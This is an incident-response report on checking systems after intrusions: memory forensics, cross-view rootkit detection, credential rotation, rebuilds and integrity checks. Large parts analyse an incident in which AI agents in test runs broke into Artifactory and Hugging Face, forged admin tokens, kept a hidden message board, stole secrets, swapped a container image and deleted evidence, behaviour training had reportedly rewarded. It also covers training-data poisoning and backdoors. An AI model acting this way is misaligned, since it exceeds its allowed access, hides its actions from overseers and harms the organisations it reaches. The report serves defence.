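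CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* analyses an implant from a critical infrastructure operator's gateway. RESURGE could edit the scripts of the tool that checks the gateway's files, so that they stopped counting mismatches and new files, and it could copy itself into the boot image. CISA warns that if a gateway's software can modify the tool that checks it, customers can't establish a trustworthy starting point without returning the device to the manufacturer. CISA therefore recommends products that customers can restore from trusted media.

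### Reading memory

*TLSCheck 2.0* (2026) notes that modern malware tends to run from memory and avoid leaving traces on disk. Investigators copy the memory while the machine is running and use software such as Volatility, an open-source toolkit, to reconstruct its contents. *An Explainable Memory Forensics Approach for Malware Analysis* (2026) lists the toolkit's checks for Linux. Some show running programs, while others look for hidden kernel modules, injected code, or changes to the table that directs programs' requests to the kernel. The checks produce a set of suspicious objects, and an analyst has to explain each one.

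A memory copy shows one moment, so it can miss an implant that runs for a minute each night. Analysts also find only the kinds of change that someone has written a check for. *TLSCheck 2.0* addresses one neglected place, a set of functions that Windows runs before a program's main code.

### Comparing two views of the same machine

A rootkit is malware that hides itself or other programs, often by changing the operating system. When an administrator lists the programs running on an infected machine, the intruder's program is missing from the list. In a cross-view comparison, investigators obtain the same list in two or more ways and look for differences.

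Suppose investigators run the ordinary command for listing processes on a Linux server at 11:40:00 and finish copying the server's memory 40 seconds later. They examine the copy on a clean machine, first following the kernel's list of processes and then scanning all the memory for anything that looks like a process record.

| Process | Name | Process command | Kernel's list | Memory scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
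| 1 | init | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 412 | Remote login service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 630 | Database | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 871 | backupd | No | Yes | Yes |
| 902 | sync | No | No | Yes |
| 955 | Log cleaner | Yes | No | No |

The log cleaner probably finished during the 40-second interval, which its log can confirm. Process 871's record gives a start time of 02:31, before that interval, so the command should have listed it. Something on the server is probably filtering the output. Process 902 might have ended earlier and left its record behind, or a rootkit might have removed it from the kernel's process list. If the kernel's scheduler still has work queued for process 902, the process is running and hidden.

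If the intruder has injected code into the remote login service (process 412), all three views still show the process as normal. The comparison also fails if the rootkit can falsify the memory copy, so it is safer to take the copy from outside the operating system.

In *RealmEye*, Qu, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a tool to find hidden programs in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware hides even from the cloud provider. The tool reads memory from a protected layer beneath the virtual machine. In a test with Diamorphine, a real Linux rootkit, the command for listing processes omitted a hidden process that appeared in the kernel's list. On a clean system, the two lists matched exactly. The tool can also set its own scanning times, because an intruder who knows when a scan is coming could briefly restore the system to normal.

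### Checking how the machine started

A firmware rootkit starts before the operating system and controls everything that starts later. It can therefore evade all of the operating system's detection methods, as *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) explains. Measured boot addresses this by recording a fingerprint of the start-up sequence in a security chip. Each component hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The chip combines each hash with the previous fingerprint to make a new one, as in Schneier and Kelsey's log, so an altered boot loader changes every later value.

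Software can add to the fingerprint but can't reset it without a restart. The chip signs the final fingerprint and sends it to another computer, which compares it with the expected fingerprint. A change like the one RESURGE makes to the boot image would cause a mismatch on a device that measures the image.

The method depends on the integrity of the code that takes the first measurement, since an intruder who controls that code can report the hash of a clean component. It also needs the correct expected hash after every update. Even then, a match covers only the state at start-up. Qu and colleagues point out that a virtual machine can pass its check at deployment and be compromised over the network later.

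### Watching for outgoing contact

Many implants contact their operator for instructions. Investigators search network records for connections that repeat at regular intervals or have no business purpose, then trace each one to the program that made it. This can reveal an implant even if investigators don't already know where it is stored.

The search has to last long enough. If an implant makes contact once every 30 days at an unknown time, a week of monitoring has a 23% chance of catching it. The records also have to cover every channel. Swarm traces found that the July agents sent data out inside DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. Many companies don't keep records of these requests.

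Some implants never initiate a connection, so months without suspicious outgoing traffic are no evidence that a machine is free of them. One program that Wolfram and colleagues describe runs inside the gateway's web service and checks incoming traffic for a particular sequence of bytes. It diverts the intruder's connection and passes all other traffic on as normal. Snow (2026) reports in *CISA Releases Update to its Malware Analysis Report on RESURGE Malware* that CISA found RESURGE can stay latent until its operator tries to connect.

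### How often the searches succeed

Researchers can test a search by planting implants and counting how many it finds. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends measuring coverage before sensitivity, because otherwise testers can't tell a weak tool from a missing log. It also treats detecting an implant and alerting an analyst as separate steps. If a tool flags 54 of 100 planted implants but analysts open 45 of the alerts, the organisation learns of only 45 of the implants.

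*Attack Effect Model based Malicious Behavior Detection* (2025) measured what common Linux monitoring tools record. The researchers used reports of real attacks and ATT&CK cases to list 85 items worth monitoring. CamFlow recorded 40% of them, Auditd 49%, eAudit 56% and Auditbeat 75%, while a combination the researchers built recorded 83.5%. A company that relied on Auditd would have no record of about half the items. These percentages aren't detection rates, because some items matter in far more attacks than others and a single attack usually involves several.

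Published detection figures are often hard to interpret. *SeqShield* (2026) describes an earlier neural network that used the timing of requests to the kernel to recognise rootkit infections with 82.8% accuracy. Accuracy counts correct results on both infected and clean samples, so if half the samples were infected, the network could have caught from 66% to 100% of the infections. Qu and colleagues' tool detected both behaviours they tested, process hiding and changes to the kernel's request table, but both came from a single rootkit on a simulated processor. Even if they counted as two independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 16% to 100%.

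A victim can't assume that a vendor's published detection rate applies to its own network, where the tools, settings and implants are different. CISA's 2024 advisory recommends that organisations test their own security tools against individual ATT&CK techniques, ideally on their production systems. The results would be a better guide than the vendor's rate to how far the victim can trust a search that finds nothing.

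### When a model writes the implant

Like indicator searches, searches for known malware do worst against newly written tools. CISA's detection rule for RESURGE, for example, requires ten patterns to be present, and a program written from scratch to do the same job would be unlikely to contain them all. *SeqShield* showed that automatically rewritten rootkits can get past signature detection. *Mutate to Bypass* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that reworks malware without human direction to evade security software.

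Searches for suspicious behaviour are more reliable. Security software on each machine records programs, file changes and network connections, and a central server can search these records again after an intrusion. *Mutate to Bypass* observes that an attacker has to avoid detection of the code, its behaviour and its presence in memory all at once, and that a single alert can expose the whole attack. But investigators set alert thresholds largely from past attacks, so a new implant may stay below them.

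A baseline comparison requires no knowledge of the implant, because it flags new files regardless of who wrote them. A complete listing also works on unfamiliar programs, but it requires knowing all the places where a program can start. A model can easily make the implant look legitimate to a reviewer by giving it a sensible name, tidy code and convincing documentation. The July agents had already disguised a malicious code change as diagnostics. Reviewers of the 60 unexplained files should therefore ask who approved each one and confirm it with that person, regardless of the file's own description.

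Neither method finds an implant that exists only in memory. A cross-view comparison can expose a hidden implant, even if nobody has seen its code before. An implant that runs openly as "backupd" will appear in every view, so investigators will find it only if they ask why the server needs that program.

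## Stolen keys, created accounts and rebuilding

An intruder with a working administrator password doesn't need to hide a program to get back in. They can sign in as the administrator does, and every file will still match its baseline. Investigators therefore have to search the organisation's accounts, keys and permissions as well as its machines. The access ends only when the intruder's credentials stop working.

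### Access without an implant

| What the intruder holds | Why it can outlast a clean-up | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| A password or access key | It works from any machine, including the intruder's own | Replacing it on every system that accepts it |
| An access token | It may keep working after the user changes the password | Revoking it, or waiting for it to expire |
| A signing key | Its holder can make new tokens | Making every service reject the key |
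| A new account | It has its own password | Deleting it, along with any keys it created |
| A delegated permission, which lets an application act for a user | It doesn't depend on the user's password | Withdrawing the whole permission |
| An enrolled device | The private network recognises the device itself | Removing the device and replacing the key that enrolled it |

The July agents held most of these. At Hugging Face they had database passwords, three types of token for the company's messaging platform, a signing key and enrolled devices. At OpenAI they created accounts. OpenAI reports that on 9 July they also obtained tokens, valid for a year, for its Artifactory software store.

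Delegated permissions are easy to overlook. On GitHub, authorising an application once can lead to many tokens, one for each machine or sign-in. Revoking one token leaves the others working, but withdrawing the authorisation revokes them all.

An intruder can also create a way in by changing network settings. On 19 July, agents created public load balancers in OpenAI's cloud account. A public load balancer passes internet traffic to internal machines, and it stays in place when those machines are rebuilt.

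### Revoking tokens while the signing key still works

A signed token typically contains the holder's name, rights and expiry date, followed by a signature that the issuer computes with its signing key. Many services check only the signature and the date, and don't confirm with the issuer that it created the token. These services can't distinguish a genuine token from one that an intruder forged with a stolen key.

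An intruder who has stolen a token-signing key can sign new administrator tokens after responders revoke the ones they find. Blocking the account named on a token doesn't stop this, because the intruder can put a different name on the next one. Rejecting every token issued before a certain time also fails, because the intruder chooses the issue date.

To stop an intruder from forging tokens with a stolen key, responders have to create a new key where the intruder can't read it and make every service stop accepting the old one. In a routine replacement, services often accept both keys for a few days so that nobody has to sign in again. After a theft, forged tokens would keep working during that time, so it is safer to drop the old key at once and accept the disruption. If even one service misses the change, the intruder can still sign in to it as an administrator.

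### OpenAI's first clean-up

OpenAI's responders had to clear agents out of Artifactory twice in July. The first compromise began on 26 June, when agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens. Within 22 minutes of gaining administrator access, they created two administrator accounts. They later installed plugins that let them run commands on the server.

A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the activity to a test run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

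Artifactory crashed late on 4 July. The next day responders found an unauthorised account, the plugins, and repositories and settings that agents had changed or created. They took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. By the time a rebuilt server came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, the responders had blocked the flawed renewal route and removed a credential that many test runs shared. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

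Agents on the rebuilt server tried to become administrators on 9 July and failed, which suggests that the repair held. The rebuild also made the clean-up less dependent on the search. OpenAI's account of 5 July mentions one unauthorised user, but its table of events lists two from 26 June. If the responders missed the second, the rebuild would still have removed it, unless they copied the old list of users to the new server.

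But at 00:06 on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents used a different flaw to reach the internet through it again. The responders had closed the known route to administrator rights but had not established that agents couldn't reach the internet through Artifactory some other way.

OpenAI also hadn't removed the intruder. Closing every way in can keep out an outsider, but OpenAI was launching these agents itself and connecting them to the new server. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) argues that training had rewarded agents for using Artifactory as a message board and a route to the internet, because both helped them score higher. If so, wiping the server deleted the messages but didn't change the model's tendency to use it this way. OpenAI's review is consistent with this. It found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication,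 such as sharing data, became much more common in one training run that contributed to the model.

The agents might also have rediscovered the method without any such habit. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and Artifactory was one of the few tools they could reach. METR found that more than 50 agents joined the new board within a few hours of its first message and sent over a thousand messages. Under either explanation, OpenAI had reason to expect the problem to return, because it had restarted similar tests with the same kind of access.

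The leaders handling the incident on 5 July didn't know enough to expect this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team had seen the message board in late May, but its significance wasn't apparent to those leaders. OpenAI describes the loss of the messages as a side effect of the rebuild, whereas Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave earlier in August, lists deleting them among the company's clean-up steps. OpenAI's written account is later and more specific, and it fits better with responders who didn't realise what the messages were.

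### The second clean-up

On 13 July, agents broke into Artifactory through another flaw, stole its signing key and forged an administrator token. OpenAI's monitoring didn't raise the alert that exposed the agents until six days later.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found the key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read. Earlier agents had left it there, together with code for forging tokens. The new agents used the key to make their own administrator token, which Artifactory accepted, so they didn't have to repeat the break-in or install an implant. Deleting the cached files wouldn't have been enough to stop them, because the earlier agents had also sent the signing key to an outside site.

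The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In between, the agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud secret store and created another administrator account. A list of stolen credentials made at the time of the alert would have missed all of these, so responders have to keep updating the list until they are sure the intruder is out.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts, ended six pods and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew to be compromised, and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI later removed Artifactory from this research environment.

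This time OpenAI also dealt with the agents. It blocked the test from running, and by 23 July staff reported they had shut down all workloads using that family of models. On 29 July they found another version with little traffic and shut that down too. OpenAI controlled the machines, the models and the job records, yet its list of where the intruder was running was incomplete for six days.

OpenAI's technical report doesn't state whether or when the company replaced the signing key or the 956 secrets. Without Artifactory, the key would have been useless in the research environment, but the secrets included credentials for other systems. OpenAI may have replaced them all without mentioning it. METR's investigation didn't cover the repairs, so the public evidence for them comes from OpenAI, which had help from the security company CrowdStrike.

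### Replacing credentials in the right order

Some credentials give access to others, so replacing them in the wrong order can expose the new ones to the intruder. The 956 secrets included Artifactory's master keys. If responders had replaced the master keys first and left the stolen cloud credentials working, agents could have returned to the secret store and read the new keys.

A safer order has six steps:

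1. List every credential the intruder could have read or created. Delinea argues that a credential is compromised as soon as the intruder can read it, whether or not anyone sees it leave.
2. Isolate the machines the intruder controls, so that they don't receive the new credentials.
3. Replace the roots of trust, meaning the signing keys, the administrator accounts of the identity system and the keys to secret stores.
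4. Replace everything that depends on them, such as database passwords and the keys that programs use to reach each other.
5. End all open sessions, withdraw delegated permissions and remove enrolled devices that nobody can explain.
6. Test that each old credential fails on every service that used to accept it.

The list from the first step usually starts out incomplete. By Intelliway's figures, replacing only the secrets found in Hugging Face's first scan would have left three-quarters of the exposed ones working. Hugging Face also replaced other secrets as a precaution, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists mass replacement among the measures that worked. But mass replacement breaks programs that nobody remembered were using an old key.

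Rebuilding matters because a machine that is still infected can expose any new password stored on it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a security consultancy, gives this advice to victims of a malicious Hugging Face package that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool. It recommends that they rebuild infected machines where they can and not rely on new credentials alone.

Sometimes there is no safe order in which to replace stolen credentials. If an administrator token gives access to the signing key, and the signing key can create an administrator token, an intruder with either one can get the other. Responders then have to disconnect the affected services from the network, replace both credentials, and only then reconnect the services.

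The final test also needs a control. If a responder tries an old key from a laptop outside the company's private network, the service may refuse the connection even though the key still works. The responder should first confirm that the new key works from the same place. If the new key succeeds and the old one fails, the service is rejecting the old key itself.

### When to rebuild instead of searching

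Hugging Face's responders rebuilt many servers because they couldn't interpret what they found. The agents had scattered code from hacking exercises across the company's systems, and some of it closely resembled rootkits. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that responders struggled to tell this code from real rootkits and rebuilt any system they had doubts about, which let them remove suspicious files without identifying each one.

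Rebuilding is also better when a company has many similar servers. If ten out of 200 contain an implant and a search finds 80% of implants, about two compromised servers will stay in use. Rebuilding all 200 removes all ten implants, as long as the source used to rebuild them is clean. This takes little work for a company with immutable infrastructure, where staff never change a running server but replace it with a new one made from a standard image. A company that set up its servers by hand over several years may need days to rebuild each one, and its staff may not remember every setting.

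After saving the evidence, responders rebuild from a source that predates the intrusion and that the intruder couldn't have altered. Restoring Artifactory from a 1 July backup would have brought back the accounts that agents created on 26 June. A backup from early June would not have included those accounts but could still have contained agents' messages, because OpenAI dates the agents' first file on the server to 20 April.

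Responders can't rely on an image's name to show that it is safe to rebuild from. Beginning on 9 July, agents at OpenAI worked to replace a container image in Artifactory's cache with one they controlled, and the cache stored it under the genuine image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it, but responders who rebuilt test machines from that cache could have installed the agents' code. They should compare each image's hash with one from the maker or a separate record.

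Responders first rebuild the systems that control others, such as the identity service and the cluster controllers, because a compromised controller can reinfect every new machine. They repair the original flaw before connecting the new machines to the network, and they issue new credentials only after switching off or isolating the old machines. They restore data separately from programs and settings.

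A rebuild can't bring back data the intruder copied. It also doesn't affect an account at an outside provider, a key stored elsewhere or what the intruder learned. Anyone who still has a copy of the code stolen from Hugging Face can study it for new flaws.

### Barracuda's advice to replace the hardware

In May 2023 Barracuda Networks discovered that intruders were exploiting a flaw in its Email Security Gateway, an appliance that filters a company's email. It released a patch within days. On 6 June it told customers to replace any compromised appliance immediately, even if it had been patched.

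The patch fixed the vulnerability but didn't reliably remove what the intruders had installed. Mandiant, which investigated for Barracuda, traced the attacks back to October 2022, so the intruders had about seven months to prepare. Soon after the patch was released, they also changed their malware and added new ways to keep access. Customers could inspect little of the appliance's internals, so they couldn't easily confirm that a cleaned one was sound.

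Ivanti's 2024 advice to reset its gateways, by contrast, relied on the reset removing everything. Barracuda's customers didn't have to rely on a reset, but they had to install new appliances. Hugging Face could get much of the same benefit at lower cost by rebuilding its cloud servers, which didn't require shipping hardware.

Barracuda's replacement advice applied to appliances that showed signs of compromise, so a compromised appliance stayed in service if the search for those signs missed it. Barracuda also told customers to change credentials connected to the appliance, which the intruders could have kept after the hardware was gone. Mandiant later described a backdoor hidden in the appliance's configuration database, which a customer could have copied to a new appliance along with the old configuration.

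### How long to keep watching

OpenAI's July timeline suggests a monitoring period of at least a week. Agents regained internet access about two days after the first rebuild, and other agents used the stolen signing key six days after its theft. But the tokens that agents obtained on 9 July were valid for a year, so they could have worked until July 2027 if nobody had revoked them or stopped trusting the key behind them.

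Responders can base the length of the monitoring period on the longest-lived credential that might have survived. If tests show that every old credential fails, they can shorten the period, although a hidden implant might still justify longer monitoring. They need to keep the logs for the whole period, or they won't be able to trace a late alert back to its cause.

Once a service rejects a stolen key, any further attempt to use it should raise an alert. The attempt may come from a program that someone forgot to update, or it may mean the intruder is still trying. Responders should also check every new account, enrolled device and delegated permission with the person who supposedly requested it.

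A forged token is harder to notice because it looks genuine. The best check is to compare the tokens services accepted with the issuer's record of the tokens it created. If services accepted 10,412 different tokens in a week and the issuer recorded creating only 10,409 of them, investigators need to explain the other three. With complete records, this comparison could have exposed the administrator token that agents forged on 13 July, six days before the alert.

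A company whose own agents caused the intrusion can also monitor their reasoning. OpenAI says its current version of this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident and tuning its monitors to recognise the behaviour involved, so the monitors may do less well on new kinds of behaviour.

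## Testing the claim that nothing was altered or destroyed

An intruder who has lost all access may still have left a wrong number in a database or a changed line in a program, and the organisation will go on using it until somebody notices. Investigators look for such changes by comparing the current data and code with a reference they know to be correct. The comparison can be quick and conclusive for a published software package, which should never change, but it is slow for a customer database that changes every second, and a careful intruder can sometimes avoid detection there.

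### What a matching hash proves

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one character in the file changes about half of those bits. If a package's hash today matches the one recorded in June, the package is the same as it was in June, because nobody knows how to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

Older hash functions give less assurance. An ordinary computer can produce two files with the same MD5 hash in seconds, and researchers did the same for SHA-1 in 2017 with much more computation. An intruder could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash, get the harmless one accepted and swap them later, but they can't use this method to imitate a file that already exists.

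As with a digest of copied evidence, a match shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone recorded the reference hash. The reference therefore has to predate the intrusion and be stored where the intruder couldn't change it, unlike the expected hashes that intruders replaced on Ivanti's gateways. For published software, good references often exist outside the company. Many software projects keep a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of each package they installed. To hide a change to an old release, an intruder would also have to change the lock files of everyone who had used it.

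Hugging Face described its container images and published packages as "verified clean", and noze adds that they matched the expected digests. This match is better evidence than a search that found nothing, because an altered package would have failed the comparison. Its strength depends on where Hugging Face kept the expected digests. Any image built between 11 and 13 July needs a different check, because its digest was created during the intrusion.

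HiddenLayer found signs of a changed container image among the agents' files and couldn't determine the purpose of the change. This doesn't contradict Hugging Face's result if the image belonged to someone else, or if the changed copy never replaced the original. Comparing the changed image's digest with Hugging Face's list would help settle whether the two findings conflict.

### Source code and its history

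Programmers usually keep source code in Git, a system that records each change as a commit. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the files, the previous commit's identifier and some details about the change:

*ID*ₙ = *H*(files, *ID*ₙ₋₁, author, date, message)

If an intruder alters commit 200 in a history of 1,000, the identifiers of commits 200 to 1,000 all change. A developer who copied the repository before the break-in can therefore check the whole history by comparing only the identifier of commit 1,000.

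The intruder can still add a new commit, which will be valid. Investigators have to review every commit made since the break-in, and they can't rely on the author's name, because whoever creates a commit can enter any name. A digital signature is better evidence, as long as the intruder didn't have the signing key. This review mattered in July because the agents had write access to some of Hugging Face's private code.

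According to noze, the review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, while Dubach reports only that no unauthorised change shipped. OpenAI says that on 13 July agents modified a private repository for the unmerged proposal that set off an automated workflow. Someone later deleted the proposal's branch. Dubach's summary is consistent with all the accounts, but noze's can't be literally true of everything the agents did, because noze also mentions the proposal.

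The deleted branch also shows that before-and-after comparisons can miss temporary changes. Lists of branches from 10 July and 14 July could match exactly even though a branch was created and deleted in between. Investigators need the hosting service's log of changes and workflow runs to detect such a branch.

Hatagale reports that the agents hoped to change a build script to read the build machine's own access token, but did not succeed. Investigators should still check everything the workflow could write to. If the workflow could alter a store of ready-made components that other jobs use, a later build could include the agents' code without any suspicious commit.

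Hugging Face's public repositories are harder to check because their owners constantly change them. The company's first disclosure reported no evidence of tampering with them. The later passage that Schneier quotes makes the stronger claim that, apart from the five customer datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces (small hosted applications) or packages "were affected".

But OpenAI describes one agent that "repurposed" a public Hugging Face dataset repository to hold private data, and another that added private rows to a public dataset. Both companies can be right if agents had created these repositories. However, agents held 14 leaked user credentials with write access, and a change made with one of these looks as if the owner made it. Hugging Face could test its claim by listing every change made with those credentials since 10 July and asking the owners which ones they recognise.

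### SolarWinds and the altered build

Users mostly run compiled programs, which a build server makes from the source code. In 2020, intruders at the software company SolarWinds used this step to put a backdoor into Orion, its network management product.

CrowdStrike, which investigated for SolarWinds, found a malicious program on the build server that checked every second whether the compiler was working on Orion. When it was, the program swapped one source file for a version containing the backdoor, then restored the original after the build. Before the swap, it checked the original's hash, because replacing an unexpected version might have caused a build error that a developer would investigate.

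The repository was clean throughout, so a review of the commits would have found nothing. SolarWinds signed the finished program as usual, and customers who checked the signature found it valid. A published hash would have matched too, because the company would have computed it from the altered file. SolarWinds distributed infected updates from March 2020, and nobody discovered the backdoor until December.

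### Independent rebuilds and public signing logs

A reproducible build could have exposed the swap. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same file, so a second builder can compare its hash with the one the company released. This requires:

- the exact source code, compiler, libraries and settings that the company used
- a build process that leaves out anything that varies, such as the current time or the machine's name
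- a second build machine that the intruder doesn't control.

The second requirement takes the most work, and the volunteers who maintain the operating system Debian have been working on it since 2013. SolarWinds later began building its software in several separate environments and comparing the results.

Two builders can still reproduce the same backdoor if they start from the same compromised source code. In 2024 a contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, hid part of a backdoor in the release archive and left that part out of the public repository. Two people who built from the archive would have got identical infected files. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra code, but someone would still have had to recognise it as malicious.

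A public signing log addresses a different problem, the theft of a company's signing key. Each time somebody signs a release, the log records the file's hash, the signer's identity and the time, in a structure that exposes later changes, like the tamper-evident logs that Crosby and Wallach designed. The company has to compare the log regularly with its own list of releases. If the log contains a release that the company doesn't recognise, someone else has signed in its name. Users' software also has to reject any file that isn't in the log, because otherwise the intruder can sign a file without logging it.

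| Where the intruder makes the change | Published hash | Review of commits | Independent rebuild | Public signing log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished file on the download server | Finds it | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if users' software checks the log |
| Build server, as at SolarWinds | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it | Misses it |
| Source code, through a new commit | Misses it | Can find it | Misses it | Misses it |
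| Separate release signed with a stolen key | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if someone tries to rebuild that release | Finds it if the company checks the log |

### The substituted image at OpenAI

Checking a file at release doesn't help if users later receive a different one. OpenAI's agents substituted their own image for a trusted CyberGym image in Artifactory's cache by exploiting a flaw in how Artifactory handled requests for container images. They published their image through an outside account, then sent Artifactory a specially written request. Artifactory used one part of the request to determine which image to download and another to determine where to store it, so it stored the agents' image under the trusted image's name.

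According to OpenAI, an agent substituted this image so that the machine it was supposed to attack in its test would start from it and come under the agent's control. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution worked but found no evidence that another workload downloaded or ran the image.

The first finding is firm because investigators could examine the image in the cache. The second depends on records of what other machines downloaded. Artifactory's log is weak evidence for the period after 13 July because agents had administrator rights there. Records from the machines that run containers would be better, since they normally include each image's digest, which would distinguish the substitute from the original even though both have the same name.

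Docker's *17,600 Actions* recommends pinning digests, which means requesting an image by its hash instead of by name alone. A machine that had pinned the genuine CyberGym image would have rejected the agents' version.

### Data that is supposed to change

Hashes don't help with a live database, because a single genuine sale changes the hash of the file that stores it. Investigators have to decide whether each change was legitimate.

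In this example, a payments company has four customers and a backup from Friday evening. An intruder broke in on Saturday and added $8,000 to Ben's balance. On Monday, investigators start with the backup and add the weekend's recorded payments:

| Customer | Friday backup | Weekend payments | Expected balance | Balance on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $500 | +$200 | $700 | $700 |
| Ben | $1,200 | −$300 | $900 | $8,900 |
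| Chen | $3,000 | none | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Dina | $10,000 | −$1,500 | $8,500 | $8,500 |
| Total | $14,700 | −$1,600 | $13,100 | $21,100 |

A row count passes because both versions have four customers. Reconciliation, which compares balances with the payments that should explain them, finds an extra $8,000.

The intruder could hide the change from a check of the totals by also subtracting $8,000 from Dina's balance. The total would then be correct, but Ben's and Dina's balances would be wrong. If the intruder instead invented an $8,000 payment to Ben, every balance would match the company's payment records. To detect that, investigators need a record outside the company's control, such as a statement from its bank, which would show no such deposit.

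Most databases also keep a transaction log that lists every change in order. Investigators can restore Friday's backup on a clean machine, replay the log and compare the result with the live database. A difference suggests that someone edited the database's files directly or altered the log. But if the intruder changed Ben's balance with an ordinary database command, the log contains that command, and replaying it produces the same false $8,900. To find such a change, investigators instead match each entry in the log with a request from the company's own application and examine the entries that have no match.

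Checking records against business rules takes less work. A refund shouldn't exceed the original payment, and the person who submits an invoice shouldn't also approve it. This check misses false records that follow the rules. For example, an intruder could change the bank account that receives a customer's money without breaking a rule or altering a balance. Customers rarely change these details, so investigators can compare them with the backup and ask the customers about every difference.

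Asking a sample of customers to confirm everything works less well. If an intruder altered 100 accounts out of a million, a random sample of 1,000 accounts has only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

In July the agents read an internal Hugging Face database. noze reports that the database was "never written", while Dubach reports only that Hugging Face found no writes from the nodes it examined. Dubach's narrower claim does not rule out a write from somewhere else. OpenAI reports that the agents had production database credentials by the afternoon of 12 July and connected an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network that night.

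The database's own transaction log could support the broader claim because it records writes from any machine. MongoDB, the database involved, keeps this log when it runs as a group of synchronised servers. The log normally has a limited size and overwrites its oldest entries, so Hugging Face would have had to save it soon after the intrusion.

### Deleted data and interrupted services

Investigators can't hash deleted data, so they compare inventories. They list the files, disks, database tables and backups that existed before the intrusion and look for a legitimate reason for each one that is now missing. They should also restore a few backups, because a backup can be present but damaged.

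Part of the evidence that the July agents destroyed nothing in Hugging Face's cloud accounts comes from Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes him as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud call as a dry run. Cloud administration logs normally include each call's settings, so Hugging Face could check this claim call by call.

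Those logs don't cover everything. Amazon's dry-run setting applies mainly to commands for virtual machines, disks and networks, and not to deleting a file from its storage service. Amazon also doesn't log individual file deletions by default. A company can still detect deletions if it had already turned on versioning, which keeps the old copy and adds a marker when somebody deletes a file.

The agents made at least one change, despite the dry runs and blocked requests. According to OpenAI's table of events, agents uploaded a bundle of stolen source code to Hugging Face's cloud storage on 13 July. This destroyed nothing, and the agents may have uploaded it through Hugging Face's own platform, but it still added data to the storage.

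Agents can also interrupt a service without running a destructive command. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity took down OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 19 July, while other agents were connecting to a live test container, an agent at OpenAI replaced the programs that accepted those connections with its own. A comparison of files on disk could miss this because the change was to the running programs. OpenAI would have reason to distrust the results of any test that used that container.

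Some deletions remove evidence. At 17:11 UTC that day, 26 minutes before OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests, somebody, presumably the agents, deleted pods and storage volumes that agents had created. OpenAI lost nothing of its own, but the volumes could have helped show what the agents had done.

### Training data and model weights

A company that trains AI models also has to check its training data and the weights, which are the numbers a model learns from that data. Hashes work well for both if the company recorded them before the intrusion. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters typically take up about 140 GB, which a computer reading 1 GB per second can hash in under three minutes. Changing even one parameter changes the hash.

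Without a sound reference, investigators have to look for the effects of tampering, which can be very hard to find. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model. The models produced gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase and behaved normally otherwise. The same number of documents worked for all four model sizes tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data.

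Reading a sample of the data would probably miss a change this small. If a dataset contains 100 million documents and 250 are poisoned, reviewers who read 10,000 at random have about a 2.5% chance of seeing one, and they might not recognise it. In July 2025, researchers studying "subliminal learning" gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting weights, so an intruder would need to know which model the company was training.

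Standard tests of the finished model may not reveal that its training data was altered. Researchers at New York University reported in January 2025 that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to give harmful medical answers. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

Searches for backdoors have improved. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that extracts parts of a model's training data, which often include poisoned examples, and reconstructs possible triggers from what it extracts. It needs the model's weights and works best when a trigger always produces the same output. A backdoor that makes a model write slightly less secure code would be harder to find, so a clean scan is weaker evidence that a model is unaltered than a matching hash.

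OpenAI's incident also involved a change to weights that no hash comparison could detect. OpenAI found that complex forms of cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing network settings, became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the intrusion. Training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. The weights file contained exactly what the training run had produced, so its hash would have matched.

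OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it on 25 July, and moved the affected family's weights to restricted storage. Including the derived models was sensible because a model trained from altered weights can inherit the alteration. To recover a sound version, OpenAI would need a copy of the weights from before the cheating took hold, and would have to review the training records to find that point.

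## Effects on other organisations

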